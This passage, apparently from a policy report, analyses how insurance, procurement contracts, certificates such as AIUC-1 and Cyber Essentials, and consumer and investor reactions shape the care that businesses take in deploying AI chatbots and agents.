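An insurer with a filing in force may use the exclusion wording but doesn't have to. *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG had all filed by April. The evidence doesn't support the headline, because the figure in the article counts filings rather than policies. AIG has said it has no current plans to use its exclusion. Alana McMullin, a lawyer whom Claims Journal also interviewed, expects rapid adoption but thinks some insurers will hold back, because a policy that excludes AI is harder to sell to businesses that use it everywhere. However, the count leaves out specialist insurers that don't have to file their wording with the states.

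### Who sells cover for AI

Insurers have the most reason to ask about a deployer's precautions when they sell *affirmative cover*, which expressly includes AI losses. CSIS describes the market for this cover as small.

| Seller | What the cover pays for | Limit or restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re | A system that performs worse than an agreed accuracy or error rate | Insurer and customer agree the measure in advance |
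| Armilla | Underperformance, false output and regulatory violations | Up to $25 million per customer |
| Testudo | Lawsuits over generative AI | Aimed at mid-sized and large deployers |
| Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company | Losses caused by AI agents | Up to $50 million per customer |
| AXA XL | Data poisoning, infringement of usage rights, breaches of the EU's AI Act | Only for firms that develop or deploy their own generative models |

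AXA XL's restriction would exclude the Spanish retailer and most other deployers, which license models that neither they nor the insurer can inspect. The insurer can examine a company's own model and training data, but a retailer that rents a chatbot can give it little to examine.

The Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, surveyed 600 corporate insurance buyers in six countries. More than 90% said they needed cover designed for AI, and more than two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for it. Their answers did not commit them to buying, and Fenwick reports that few firms have yet bought such products.

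Insurers keep the limits low partly because one fault could affect thousands of customers at once. Trout and colleagues report that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments. If one model began giving dangerous advice about cleaning products, every retailer that used it might file a claim in the same month, whereas house fires in different cities rarely happen at the same time.

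### AIUC-1

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), based in San Francisco, launched in July 2025 with three products that it sells together, according to Insurance Journal (2025): a safety standard (AIUC-1) for AI agents, audits against that standard, and liability insurance for the companies that sell agents and for their customers.

AIUC-1 has 51 requirements in six areas, says ElevenLabs' *What is AIUC-1?*, a page by a voice AI company that holds the certificate. Which controls apply depends on what the agent can do. The Cloud Security Alliance summarises the areas:

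- Data and privacy covers rules on customer data and safeguards against leaks.
- Security covers attempts to trick the agent into ignoring its instructions.
- Safety covers outside testing, monitoring and human review of harmful output.
- Reliability covers false statements and actions the agent had no authority to take.
- Accountability covers who approves the agent, and what happens when it fails.
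- Society covers misuse such as cyberattacks.

AIUC-1 certification takes four to eight weeks, according to PowerToFly's *AIUC-1 explained*. The auditors define which agent, tools and data they will examine, collect documents, test the agent and write a report. Cursor's coding assistant went through thousands of evaluations. Unlike ISO/IEC 42001, AIUC-1 covers the agent's own answers and actions, so it is more likely to catch an agent inventing a return period.

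The British standards body BSI offers the certificate (*AIUC Agentic AI Certification*), and in October 2026 the American accountants' institute, the AICPA, announced an assurance certification with AIUC (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). The involvement of these established certifiers makes the scheme more credible to buyers, though it is not much evidence of how many agents have passed.

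ElevenLabs and Cursor are providers, so most of the benefit would reach deployers indirectly. A shop that builds a phone agent with ElevenLabs' software writes its own instructions, connects its own price list and decides whether the agent may issue refunds. An audit of the vendor's product could miss a mistake in any of these. The shop's customers would learn more from a certificate for its own agent, but an audit that takes weeks is a lot to ask of a firm with one chatbot.

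AIUC's business model also creates conflicting incentives. AIUC earns money when companies meet the standard it wrote, which gives it a reason to keep the standard easy. Credit-rating agencies had a similar incentive before 2008, when the issuers of securities paid for the ratings. But an insurer that certifies a dangerous agent may have to pay for the consequences. How much this offsets the incentive to be lenient depends on how much of the loss AIUC bears itself. In Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*, ElevenLabs said its certification had let "leading insurers" cover it, so other companies may carry much of the risk. ElevenLabs also contributed to the standard's requirements for voice agents. None of this makes the tests worthless, but outsiders would need incident rates for certified and uncertified agents to know whether certified agents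 are safer.

### Will AI insurance repeat the record of cyber insurance?

Insurers have had more than two decades to make companies more secure against hacking. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) argue in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that insurers have largely failed, and that making AI safer will be harder still.

They find a fault at nearly every step of the mechanism above. To set a price, an insurer needs to know how often losses happen and how large they are, but companies kept most cyber incidents secret. Insurers did not foresee the jump in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020, and they doubled or tripled many customers' premiums. They judged applicants by long questionnaires, which could establish that a firm used encryption but not whether it had configured it properly. Insurers therefore set most premiums by revenue or industry, so a firm that improved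 its security saved little. An insurer that checked more strictly would have lost customers to competitors.

Insurers also had weak evidence about which safeguards worked. The lawyers they sent in after an attack sometimes preferred to have no record of which safeguards had been in place, since victims could use it in court. Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that insurers will tend to use lawyers and symbolic safeguards to reduce their customers' liability, without much reducing the underlying danger.

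Andrews reports that the insurer Coalition analysed nearly 200 cyber claims from 2023 to 2025 and found that 5% of those about web privacy involved chatbots. The claimants argued that the chatbot's opening message should have told them the conversation was being recorded. An insurer that warns its customers about such claims will get them to add a sentence about recording to the greeting. That sentence is useful to people who care about being recorded, but it doesn't change the chatbot's answers.

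Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, replies that every new risk starts without loss records. He argues that insurers can test a live AI system cheaply, which they could never do with a nuclear plant, and that they already know what a copyright lawsuit or a public scandal costs. He adds that cyber insurers have improved, since many now scan customers' systems continuously and they have agreed to require some controls, such as a second proof of identity at login. Trout is a research fellow at AIUC, which sells the kind of testing he recommends, but he did the research before he joined and AIUC did not fund it.

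Testing can replace loss records for small, frequent errors. Suppose the Spanish retailer's insurer runs 1,000 simulated chats and the chatbot makes five false refund promises. At 200,000 real chats a year, that suggests about 1,000 false promises. If one in ten costs the retailer €30, the insurer can expect losses of about €3,000. The risk of rare injuries is much harder to estimate. If the same 1,000 chats produce no dangerous answers, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3% at the usual 95% confidence level, or up to 600 dangerous answers a year. Lowering that limit to 20 a year would take 30,000 tests without a dangerous answer. Testers can find dangerous answers more efficiently by asking mostly about bleach and solvents, but then the failure rate in testing no longer matches the rate among ordinary customers, and the insurer has to guess how the two relate.

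Trout's second argument is that insurance can help even if insurers price badly. A premium based only on a company's size or the scale of its AI use still rises as the company uses more AI, so it discourages uses that aren't worth their risk. In the accident model, such a premium could lead the hardware chain to drop a chatbot that earns less than its total cost to everyone, but it wouldn't lead the chain to test a chatbot it keeps. Trout also points out that cyber insurance has become profitable, with payouts well under control relative to premiums. That is weak evidence that insured companies became safer, because an insurer can get the same result by charging more.

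He thinks insurers do the most good where firms had poor incentives to begin with. His examples come from the companies that develop the most advanced models. These companies race for market share, gain little from safety research that rivals can copy, and could cause disasters too large for them to pay for. An insurer that covers the whole industry captures more of the benefit of safety research, much as an insurer of every house on a street gains from making any one of them fireproof.

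For ordinary deployers, the two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Trout's longer paper finds much less room for insurers to reduce product accidents and small losses, because customers already put some pressure on the seller. Chatbot errors are often losses of this kind. Schwarcz and Wolff list chatbots that give customers wrong advice or prices among the risks insurers will struggle to price, but accept that crashes of self-driving cars should be easier to price. Trout agrees that insurers sometimes pay lawyers to hide findings instead of paying for better security. Both sides want governments to require more disclosure, starting with the facts about incidents that insurers have failed to collect themselves.

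### What insurers achieved elsewhere

The clearest measurement of what monitoring does comes from car insurance. In their 2021 working paper *Buying Data from Consumers*, the economists Yizhou Jin and Shoshana Vasserman studied a large American insurer that offered drivers a possible discount if they let it track their driving for a short period. Drivers who accepted became about 30% safer while the insurer was monitoring them. This large effect came from tying the price to how carefully people drove, which a flat premium does not do.

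The effect was found among drivers who chose to be monitored, though, and safer drivers were more willing to accept. Careful deployers would probably be the first to let an insurer read their chat logs, while a company that would rather not examine its chatbot could decline and pay the ordinary premium. Drivers also control their own driving, whereas a shop that licenses a chatbot can restrict what it does but often can't correct the model.

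Pooled claims can help identify useful safety measures, as they did in anaesthesia. From the mid-1980s, the American Society of Anesthesiologists' Closed Claims Project collected files on settled malpractice claims from many insurers. In 1989, Tinker and colleagues reported in *Anesthesiology* that reviewers of about 1,100 of these cases judged that better monitoring devices could have prevented nearly a third of the injuries. In most of those cases, the devices needed were a blood oxygen monitor and a monitor for carbon dioxide in the breath. The society made the oxygen monitor standard by 1990. Trout and colleagues credit the project with contributing to a sharp fall in deaths.

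It is hard to say how much of the fall was due to the Closed Claims Project, since the society had adopted its first monitoring standards in 1986 and the devices were spreading anyway. The project is still a useful comparison for chatbots. When a patient stops breathing on the operating table, there is a record and an insurer's file, the possible causes are few, and one or two instruments could address many cases. A customer who breathes fumes at home may never tell anyone that a chatbot was involved. The project also drew on closed claims from insurers willing to open their files, and no AI insurer yet has a comparable stock.

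AI insurers most readily cite Underwriters Laboratories as a precedent. Insurers founded it in 1894 to deal with the hazards of electricity, and it developed standards for equipment and tested products against them. There is no reliable figure for how many fires it prevented, because wiring, building materials and fire brigades improved over the same decades. Governments also reinforced the private pressure. According to CSIS, fire underwriters also founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896, and state and local governments then wrote its model codes into law. Builders who follow such a code today are therefore meeting the legal minimum.

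Trout also reports that in the 1970s, insurers estimated about one serious nuclear accident per 400 years of reactor operation, while a government report estimated one per 20,000. The insurers' estimate proved much closer. This is good evidence that insurers can price a danger with few past losses, but they were studying a small, known set of plants that a federal regulator also inspected. Trout credits insurers' safety engineers with a 50% fall in workplace injury rates between 1926 and 1945, after states had made employers pay for injuries regardless of fault. Machinery and working conditions also changed over those years, so we can't tell from this figure how much of the fall was due to insurers.

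The oil drillers covered by Texas's bonding rule resemble small deployers more closely, since many had little money of their own. But the state required every driller to find a guarantor, whereas a small firm can deploy a chatbot without one.

### What an exclusion does to care

An insurer that excludes AI leaves the deployer to bear the loss, which could make the deployer more careful. If the hardware chain had silent cover at a flat premium, it spent $20,000 on care. Once it learns that it would have to pay any chatbot claim from its own funds, it has reason to spend $35,000 again, which would cut the accident probability from 6.7% to 5%. The exclusion removes the moral hazard, but it also leaves the chain, and any customer it injures, without an insurer to pay.

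Firms in the chain can respond to a change in their cover only if they know about it. Fenwick warns that insurers may narrow cover through revised definitions and small changes to the base form, so that policyholders find out when they make a claim. *What construction companies should know*, by the large insurance broker Gallagher, says that contractors may "unknowingly" accept uninsured risk. Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI*, tells brokers that most of their clients have not checked. Brokers and law firms gain from such warnings, and none of these sources surveys how many firms know their cover has changed. The warnings are still plausible for small firms. According to the Trades Coverage report, large construction companies employ people to follow changes in policy wording, while smaller ones depend on their broker.

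A chain that doesn't know about the exclusion keeps spending $20,000, and the accident probability stays at 6.7%, but an accident might now bankrupt it. A chain with assets of $400,000 behaves the same way even if it knows about the exclusion, because it never had enough to lose. Small firms are therefore likely to be the last to notice an exclusion and the least able to respond to it.

Some firms will respond by using less AI. A clause as broad as Berkley's removes a company's cover whether or not it tests its chatbot thoroughly, so the clause gives firms a reason to avoid AI but no guidance on using it safely. Avoiding AI is good for society if the chatbot wasn't worth its risks, but not if customers are left with an unanswered phone line instead.

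Exclusions may also make harm harder to trace. Fenwick notes that cover often depends on how the claimant frames the case. An injured customer who wants the insurer's money has a reason to sue the shop over bad advice without mentioning the software that wrote it. The chain has a reason not to record which answers came from AI. An insurer that no longer pays for chatbot accidents has no reason to ask about the chatbot when the chain renews its policy.

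## Do large buyers raise the standard?

Large buyers can get suppliers to take precautions that no law requires by refusing to buy without them. They ask for care before any accident, so they can influence firms that lawsuits barely deter. Suppose a 12-person company in Ohio runs AI phone agents for other businesses and has assets of $50,000. Retesting its agents after every software change would cost $15,000 a year and cut the yearly chance of a ruinous claim from 10% to 7%. The company wouldn't test, because it can lose only its $50,000, which makes the lower risk worth $1,500 a year to it. But it would test if a bank required testing as a condition of a contract that would bring in $60,000 a year in profit.

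### Questionnaires, clauses, audits and certificates

The bank's purchasing staff usually start with a questionnaire. They might ask which AI model the phone agent uses, where the recordings go and who can switch the agent off. A security manager at Cafcass, which advises English family courts about children's welfare, said that answering one security questionnaire could take him up to four hours. His account appears in Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024), a study for the UK government of its cybersecurity certificate.

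The bank can then turn the most important answers into contract terms, such as a promise to warn it before changing the model. An audit right lets the bank check compliance, for example by reading the agent's logs or making test calls. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks to secure rights of access, inspection and audit in contracts for IT services that support their critical functions. The duty falls on the bank, but a small supplier has to accept these terms if it wants the contract.

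A certificate can replace some of this work, because one audit can answer the same questions for many buyers. A bank could require ISO/IEC 42001 certification before buying, as many buyers already do with the older information security standard, ISO/IEC 27001. The savings are often smaller than suppliers hope. One large company told Pye Tait Consulting that holding Cyber Essentials had never allowed it to skip the rest of a customer's questionnaire.

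### A federal clause on its way to a small supplier

The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts for much of the US government, has a standard clause for buying AI that took effect on 19 October 2026. It covers products built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports its main terms:

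- The contractor "must use reasonable efforts" to make the model accurate and have it admit uncertainty.
- The government may run automated tests for bias, truthfulness and safety, and may suspend use of the model at any time.
- The contractor must report, within seven calendar days, any material change that weakens safety guardrails or makes the output less truthful.
- The main contractor must use "best efforts" to vet its AI subcontractors, and remains responsible for carrying out the clause.

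Suppose the Department of Veterans Affairs hires a large contractor to run a phone line about travel claims, and the contractor hires the Ohio company to build and operate the agent. Because the company would be operating a language model that processes government data, the contractor would have to pass the clause on to it, as the law firm Wiley explains in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026).

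The Ohio company's contract now requires it to disclose when its agent's safeguards have weakened, though no statute does. To notice such a change within a week, it needs a fixed set of test calls to run before and after each update. It can then run the same tests for its other customers at little extra expense, so a shop that never asked for tests may get a safer agent.

The company will have more trouble passing the duty on to the provider whose model it rents. The law firm Baker Botts gave the example of a 200-person firm selling a document analysis tool to the same department. Under GSA's March 2026 draft, that firm would have had to vouch for an AI provider whose online terms it couldn't negotiate. Some providers may not know they are supporting a federal contract, according to *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and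 Robbins, 2026). The contractors' association PSC (2026) called the duties unworkable for developers of open-weight models. Anyone can download and run these models, so a developer may never learn who uses them.

GSA has since limited the duty to subcontractors that handle government data. The clause also overrides conflicting commercial terms, but that doesn't give a 12-person company the leverage to make a large provider send it warnings. The company may find out that the model has changed only through its own test calls.

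In March 2025, a network of public buyers supported by the European Commission updated its model contract clauses for AI, which European public buyers can use as a template. There is a full version for high-risk systems and a light version for others. A Spanish town hall could attach the light version when buying a chatbot that answers questions about parking permits. The contract would then require the supplier to provide risk management, documentation and human oversight that the AI Act does not require for such a chatbot. A voluntary code under Article 95 of the Act could contain the same promises, but the town hall can enforce them because they are in its contract. The clauses are optional and leave out payment and liability, so the town hall has to decide what the supplier owes for a breach.

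### Websites with a seal of trust

A buyer who relies on a certificate needs to know whether certified firms are safer than others. Adverse selection can make them less safe, because a firm that customers have reason to distrust gains most from a certificate. Edelman (2009) tested this in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, using the privacy seals that websites displayed to reassure visitors.

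Edelman used data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software automatically visited websites. SiteAdvisor gave each sign-up form its own email address and counted the messages that arrived. It also downloaded the programs each site offered, installed them on isolated virtual computers and scanned for spyware. Edelman compared the results for about half a million of the most popular sites with the membership lists of two seal schemes, TRUSTe and BBBOnLine.

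| Seal | Certified sites rated untrustworthy | Uncertified sites rated untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe | 50 of 924 (5.4%) | 13,148 of 528,457 (2.5%) |
| BBBOnLine | 3 of 287 (1.0%) | 13,196 of 529,094 (2.5%) |

Sites with a TRUSTe seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. The seal still predicted untrustworthiness after Edelman controlled for a site's popularity and type, and when he compared only sites that offered downloads or sign-up forms. BBBOnLine examined applicants more closely and did better. Only three of its sites were untrustworthy, compared with about seven expected at the average rate, but chance could explain the difference. Its stricter checks were also slow, and it later closed the scheme to new applicants.

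TRUSTe relied mostly on sites' own assessments and on complaints from users. Between January 2003 and the time of the study it received 3,416 complaints, and by its own account none of them required a site to change anything. Sites paid TRUSTe up to $7,999 a year for the seal, so TRUSTe lost money when it rejected or expelled one. The scheme also seems to have deteriorated as it grew. Judged by their later conduct, 1.8% of its members in January 2000 were untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% in January 2006.

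TRUSTe (2006) disputed an early version of the study, replying that 12% of applicants failed to earn the seal and that every certified site had to change something first. Both sides could be right. If the worst sites are the most eager to apply, certification could improve every one of them and still leave the group below average. Edelman measured how certified and uncertified sites compare, which is what a shopper choosing between two sites needs to know. The study doesn't cover how much each firm changed, which we would need to know to find out whether a buyer's demand for a certificate raises standards.

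SiteAdvisor also tested for things TRUSTe's rules didn't restrict, such as how many emails a site sent. Edelman, who sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, argues that visitors took the seal as a general sign of good conduct. Buyers could misread ISO/IEC 42001 in the same way.

### Cyber Essentials and the 92% figure

The UK's Cyber Essentials scheme seems to show the opposite pattern. Launched in 2014, it covers five basic controls: firewalls, secure settings, user access, malware protection and prompt updates. A firm earns the basic certificate by assessing itself and having an outside body review its answers. The Plus certificate also requires an assessor to test the firm's systems. Since 2014, central government has required certification for some contracts, including those that involve handling personal information.

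Certified organisations are 92% less likely to make a cyber insurance claim than uncertified ones, according to the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The figure comes from the provider of the free insurance that smaller firms receive with the certificate. NCSC reported a figure of 60% for small and medium-sized firms in its *Annual Review 2022*, and 80% in its 2023 review. The 2023 review compared certified organisations with uncertified ones that had the same insurance policy, so differences in cover don't explain the gap, but other differences between the firms might.

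Selection alone could produce a gap this large. Suppose that certification makes no firm safer, and that 1% of careful firms and 15% of careless ones make a claim each year. If every certified firm is careful and four in five uncertified firms are careless, 12.2% of uncertified firms make a claim, so certified firms are 92% less likely to do so.

Pye Tait Consulting surveyed 606 organisations that held or had held the certificate, and asked how far they would have adopted each of the five controls without it. The average answers ranged from 8.4 to 9.2 out of 10. If those answers are accurate, the certificate mostly identified firms that were already careful. But managers tend to overestimate what they would have done anyway, and some of the interviews suggest that the scheme changed what firms did. One large company found that 500 to 600 of its machines were near the end of their supported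 life, and said nobody would have been watching them without the scheme.

Good evidence supports the controls themselves. Researchers led by Jose Such examined 200 weaknesses that attackers could exploit over the internet and judged that the five controls would deal with 99% of them. In a later study of 20 small and medium-sized firms, the controls fully dealt with 69% of the weaknesses and partly with another 29%. Both results assume that firms apply the controls properly, which a self-assessment can't guarantee.

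Self-selection is less of a problem when a large buyer asks all its suppliers to certify. One of the UK's largest wealth managers asked more than 2,800 independent partner firms to obtain the Plus certificate, and NCSC reports that security incidents fell by about 80%. This is probably the best evidence that a buyer's demand can make small firms safer. But it is a simple before-and-after comparison, published by the body that promotes the scheme, and the wealth manager may have introduced other safeguards at the same time.

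Government buying affects who gets certified under Cyber Essentials. In Pye Tait Consulting's survey, 35% of certified organisations gave government contracts as their main reason for first getting the certificate. Only 15% had made it mandatory for their own suppliers, though another third were considering doing so. British banks including Barclays, Lloyds and NatWest have joined NCSC in promoting it across their supply chains. But a decade after its launch, only about 31,000 of more than five million eligible organisations held a certificate, according to The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics*. Large buyers' demands seem to weaken quickly as they pass down the supply chain.

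Pye Tait Consulting also found 53 organisations that were certified to ISO/IEC 27001 but not to Cyber Essentials, and 42% of them met only some of the five basic controls. The sample is small, but it suggests that a firm can pass an audit of its management system and still lack ordinary safeguards. ISO/IEC 42001 is also a management standard, so a buyer who wants to know whether a phone agent gives safe answers should also ask for test results.

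### Who checks the AI auditors?

A certificate is only as reliable as the firm that issues it, and there is little direct evidence about the quality of AI assurance firms. In New York, state auditors found problems with the quality and independence of the bias audits they reviewed, as described earlier. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Frontier AI Auditing* that outsiders check AI systems less rigorously than they check consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains.

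Their paper covers companies that develop the most advanced models. It ranks audits on four levels, from those that rely heavily on information the company provides to those that could rule out serious deception by the company. The best current practice reaches only the lowest level, and the top two aren't yet feasible. The paper recommends accrediting auditors, creating a body to supervise them, and looking for ways to pay them that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. It also recommends that an audit's conclusions lapse when the system changes. Several of its contributors work for organisations that assess AI companies and might gain from tougher requirements, but Edelman found the incentive problem it describes at TRUSTe.

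Some checks on certifiers are starting to appear. Since July 2025, ISO/IEC 42006 has set requirements for the bodies that certify companies to ISO/IEC 42001. Trout and colleagues also want accreditation for AI auditors, and urge governments to recognise private standards in procurement if those standards prove effective. If a government made a standard compulsory before anyone knew whether it worked, certifiers would gain customers but have little reason to be strict.

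### Buyers who want fewer limits

Large buyers can also push suppliers to remove precautions. In early 2026, the US Defense Department pressed Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to allow any lawful use of them. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on the mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. It argued that current models weren't reliable enough for such weapons and that the law hadn't caught up with the surveillance that AI makes possible. The department held that the law already governs what it may do and that a supplier shouldn't set further limits on military operations.

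In late February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the department moved to label the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued. In March, Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures while the lawsuit continued. In April, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a similar designation made under a different statute.

GSA's first draft of its AI clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have licensed agencies to use a system "for any lawful Government purpose" and barred the system from refusing requests because of the supplier's own discretionary policies. A contractor whose chatbot declined certain requests as a precaution could have been in breach. The draft followed what Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) calls the government's "very public breakup" with Anthropic.

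Suppliers objected, and the June redraft removed both terms. But the March draft already contained the duty to report weakened safety guardrails within seven days. The government wanted to know about changes to a product's safeguards and to decide for itself which ones would restrict its work. A buyer that powerful can make a supplier more careful in some ways and less careful in others, and a small contractor has little say in either.

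Private buyers may also accept weaker assurance for a lower price. In October 2025, Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said the company's customer service agent relied heavily on Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese firm Alibaba, and called the model good, fast and cheap. In November 2026, the chairs of two US House committees called American companies' use of cheap Chinese open-weight models a security risk.

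Running a downloaded model has some safety advantages, because the deployer can keep its customers' data on its own servers and the model can't change without the deployer's knowledge. But there may be no vendor to answer a questionnaire, accept an audit or pay compensation, and the deployer has to supply any safeguards that the model lacks. Airbnb's choice suggests that price and performance can matter more to a buyer than these assurances, though it doesn't show that customers get worse answers.

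The federal government is stricter about where a model comes from. GSA's clause has rules on foreign control, but Will reports that contractors don't have to pass them down for models whose weights, code and training data are all public. This exemption doesn't cover models with only public weights.

### People without a purchasing department

Procurement protects the parties to the contract. GSA's clause specifies in detail who may see, store or train on government data, because a leak would harm the government. A veteran who gets a wrong answer about a travel claim may benefit from the accuracy requirement, but he isn't a party and usually couldn't enforce it.

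Someone who downloads a companion chatbot has even less influence. She can't send its maker a questionnaire, inspect its logs or ask for different contract terms, and the maker loses only one subscription if she leaves. But an organisation sometimes buys on behalf of individual users, as when a school chooses a tutoring app for its pupils. The school can ask how the app responds to a distressed child, and has good reason to if it expects to share the blame when something goes wrong.

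Employers choose the software that scores job applicants, and their purchasing staff are more likely to ask whether it is secure and saves recruiters' time than whether it overlooks good candidates, whom the employer will never meet. Government purchasing doesn't fill this gap, because GSA's clause normally excludes AI that contractors use internally. A federal contractor can comply with the clause and still screen its own job applicants with an untested tool.

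## Do customers, investors and platforms reward safer AI?

Individual consumers can refuse to pay for a chatbot they think is unsafe. If enough did, safety would be profitable even without lawsuits or contracts. But before subscribing, they can see only the chatbot's price and manner, so they can't tell how often it gives dangerous answers.

### Safety that buyers cannot see

Suppose that half of the personal-advice apps on sale are careful and half are careless. A careful app is worth $15 a month to a subscriber and costs $11 per subscriber to run, while a careless one is worth $5 and costs $3. Buyers who can't tell them apart will pay at most the average, $10, so a careful app loses at least $1 a month on every subscriber, and its owner either drops the precautions or closes it. Buyers then come to expect careless apps and pay no more than $5. This is Akerlof's market for lemons. Each subscription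 now creates $2 of value instead of the $4 a careful app would have created.

A label can solve this if buyers trust it. With the label, the careful app could charge $15 a month and earn $4 per subscriber before paying for the audit, compared with $2 if it were careless. If the audit costs $24,000 a year, certification pays only above 1,000 subscribers. A smaller app would stay uncertified however careful it was, so buyers couldn't treat a missing label as a sign of danger.

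A warranty can distinguish a careful app from a careless one without an auditor. Suppose one subscriber in 1,000 gets a harmful answer from the careful app each month, and one in 100 from the careless app. A promise to pay $1,500 for every such answer would cost the careful app $1.50 per subscriber a month. It would cost the careless app $15, the whole price it could charge, so it couldn't afford to make the same promise. But to collect, a subscriber has to notice the harm and prove its source, as in a lawsuit. Warranties therefore suit events that leave a record, such as the copyright claims that Microsoft promises to defend its business customers against.

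Sellers can also describe their own products, as Apple has required app developers to do since December 2020 through a privacy label modelled on food nutrition tables. *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (Erlei, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found these labels often don't match what the apps' policies permit. If nobody checks a seller's label, it gives careful sellers no advantage, because careless ones can write the same thing.

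### What people pay for protection

Erlei and colleagues also tested what people would pay for a label they could fully trust. They gave 610 online participants real money and a choice between a standard basket of products and an AI-personalised one. The personalised basket paid more, but the participant's data might leak to a pricing algorithm, which would offer a worse deal later. Participants then bid for a label guaranteeing a system that would not leak their data in a second round, under rules that made bidding the label's true value to them the best strategy.

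Someone who cared only about the money would have bid 15 coins, worth 30 cents. Participants who had used the AI system bid 17.7 coins on average, and those who hadn't bid 13.6. People were willing to pay roughly what the protection was worth, at least when the label was perfect, the loss came within minutes and they could count it in coins. Erlei and colleagues acknowledge that few real labels meet these conditions.

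Uncertainty about the chance of a leak also made people less willing to use the AI system when their data was at stake. When participants knew that the chance was 30%, about half of them used the system, whether or not their data was at stake. When they knew only that it was between 10% and 50%, 34% of those who risked leaking their age, gender and income used the system, compared with 56% of a group that faced an equivalent random charge. A firm with a low failure rate may therefore gain customers by publishing it. Participants who had suffered a leak were more likely than others to use the system in the second round, but only those who had chosen it in the first round could suffer one, so this is weak evidence that leaks don't matter to people.

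A June 2026 survey of 1,999 American users of AI assistants found larger sums. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, asked each respondent to choose six times between two hypothetical plans that differed in price and data handling. On average, respondents valued having no human read their conversations at $11.20 a month, having no sponsored answers at $6.46, and having no training on their chats at $2.97. For highly sensitive tasks, the first figure rose to $15.24.

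Customers would apparently pay to stop deployers from reading their conversations, but reading a sample of them is one of the main ways a deployer can find dangerous answers. Automated checks could avoid part of this conflict, though someone still has to read the chats that a filter flags.

People had done less than they said they would do. More than 80% of Zou's respondents worried about how companies used their conversations, but only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy. About 60% didn't know whether their assistant trained on their chats. Those who knew used more protective tools, such as temporary chats, and this difference was larger than the one associated with an extra point of concern on a five-point scale. Ignorance probably explains part of the gap between concern and action, though people who care about privacy are also more likely to look up the policy.

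A reputation for safety may bring in customers without supporting a higher price. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) surveyed people on which tasks they would hand to AI. Greater trust in AI raised the odds that someone would pay a monthly fee at all by about half, but had no clear effect on how much they would pay. The median fee was $8.99 for help at work and $2 for mental health and emotional support, so an app for lonely people has little subscription income to fund safeguards.

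These studies concern data handling or AI services in general. None measured what people would pay for a chatbot that gives fewer dangerous answers. The privacy figures may be a poor guide to that amount, because most people can imagine a stranger reading their messages more easily than a chatbot misleading them.

### What AI failures do to share prices

If customers leave after a failure, a listed firm's share price should fall as soon as investors hear of the failure, because the price reflects expected profits. Researchers measure the fall with an *event study*. They use the months before the news to estimate how the share normally moves with the market, then predict its return for each day around the news. The sum of the differences between the actual and predicted returns is the *cumulative abnormal return*.

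Song, Deng and Wang (2024), in *Are companies better off with AI?*, studied 120 failures of AI services at listed companies and found that the failures reduced the firms' value. Small firms lost proportionately more than large ones, and recent failures cost more than older ones. Accuracy failures cost the most, followed by failures of safety, privacy and fairness. This order fits the earlier finding that reputation protects customers better than strangers, since a wrong answer usually hurts the firm's own customers.

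Estimates of investors' losses after AI incidents vary widely. Durongkadej, Hu and Wang (2024), in *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?*, found an average short-term loss of 21% at five American financial firms, and a loss of 0.13% over three days across the industry. With only five firms in the sample, one or two already in trouble could account for most of the 21% average.

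In *Do current regulations prevent unethical AI practices?*, Méndez-Suárez, Simón-Moya and Muñoz-de Prat (2023) examined 31 fines of at least €450,000 under the EU's data protection law, for what they classed as violations of AI ethics. They measured the firms' stock returns from five trading days before each fine to five days after. Only three fines were followed by statistically significant falls, of about 9% to 13%, and the size of the fine made no clear difference. They conclude that some firms treat a fine as a price worth paying.

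Even those three falls are uncertain. The study dates Amazon's €746 million fine to February 2022, but Amazon had disclosed it in July 2021, so the 13% fall attributed to the fine probably had another cause. Ticketmaster's parent company lost 20% more than expected from market movements around the time of its fine, but the researchers couldn't distinguish even that from the share's ordinary swings in 2020.

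Timing explains much of the disagreement. A regulator usually fines a firm long after the public has learned what went wrong. British Airways disclosed the theft of its customers' card details in September 2018, and the regulator fined it in October 2020. Studies of fines therefore mostly measure whether the penalty was larger than investors expected, while studies of failures measure how investors first reacted to the news.

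The averages also depend on which firms and incidents a study includes. Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali (2025) found in *The Dynamics of Stock Market Responses Following the Cyber-Attacks News* that investors reacted more negatively when society expected the firm to protect people's data or when its sector was more vulnerable to attack. Studies of news reports leave out failures that nobody reports, which cost shareholders nothing, so the averages overstate what a typical chatbot error costs a company.

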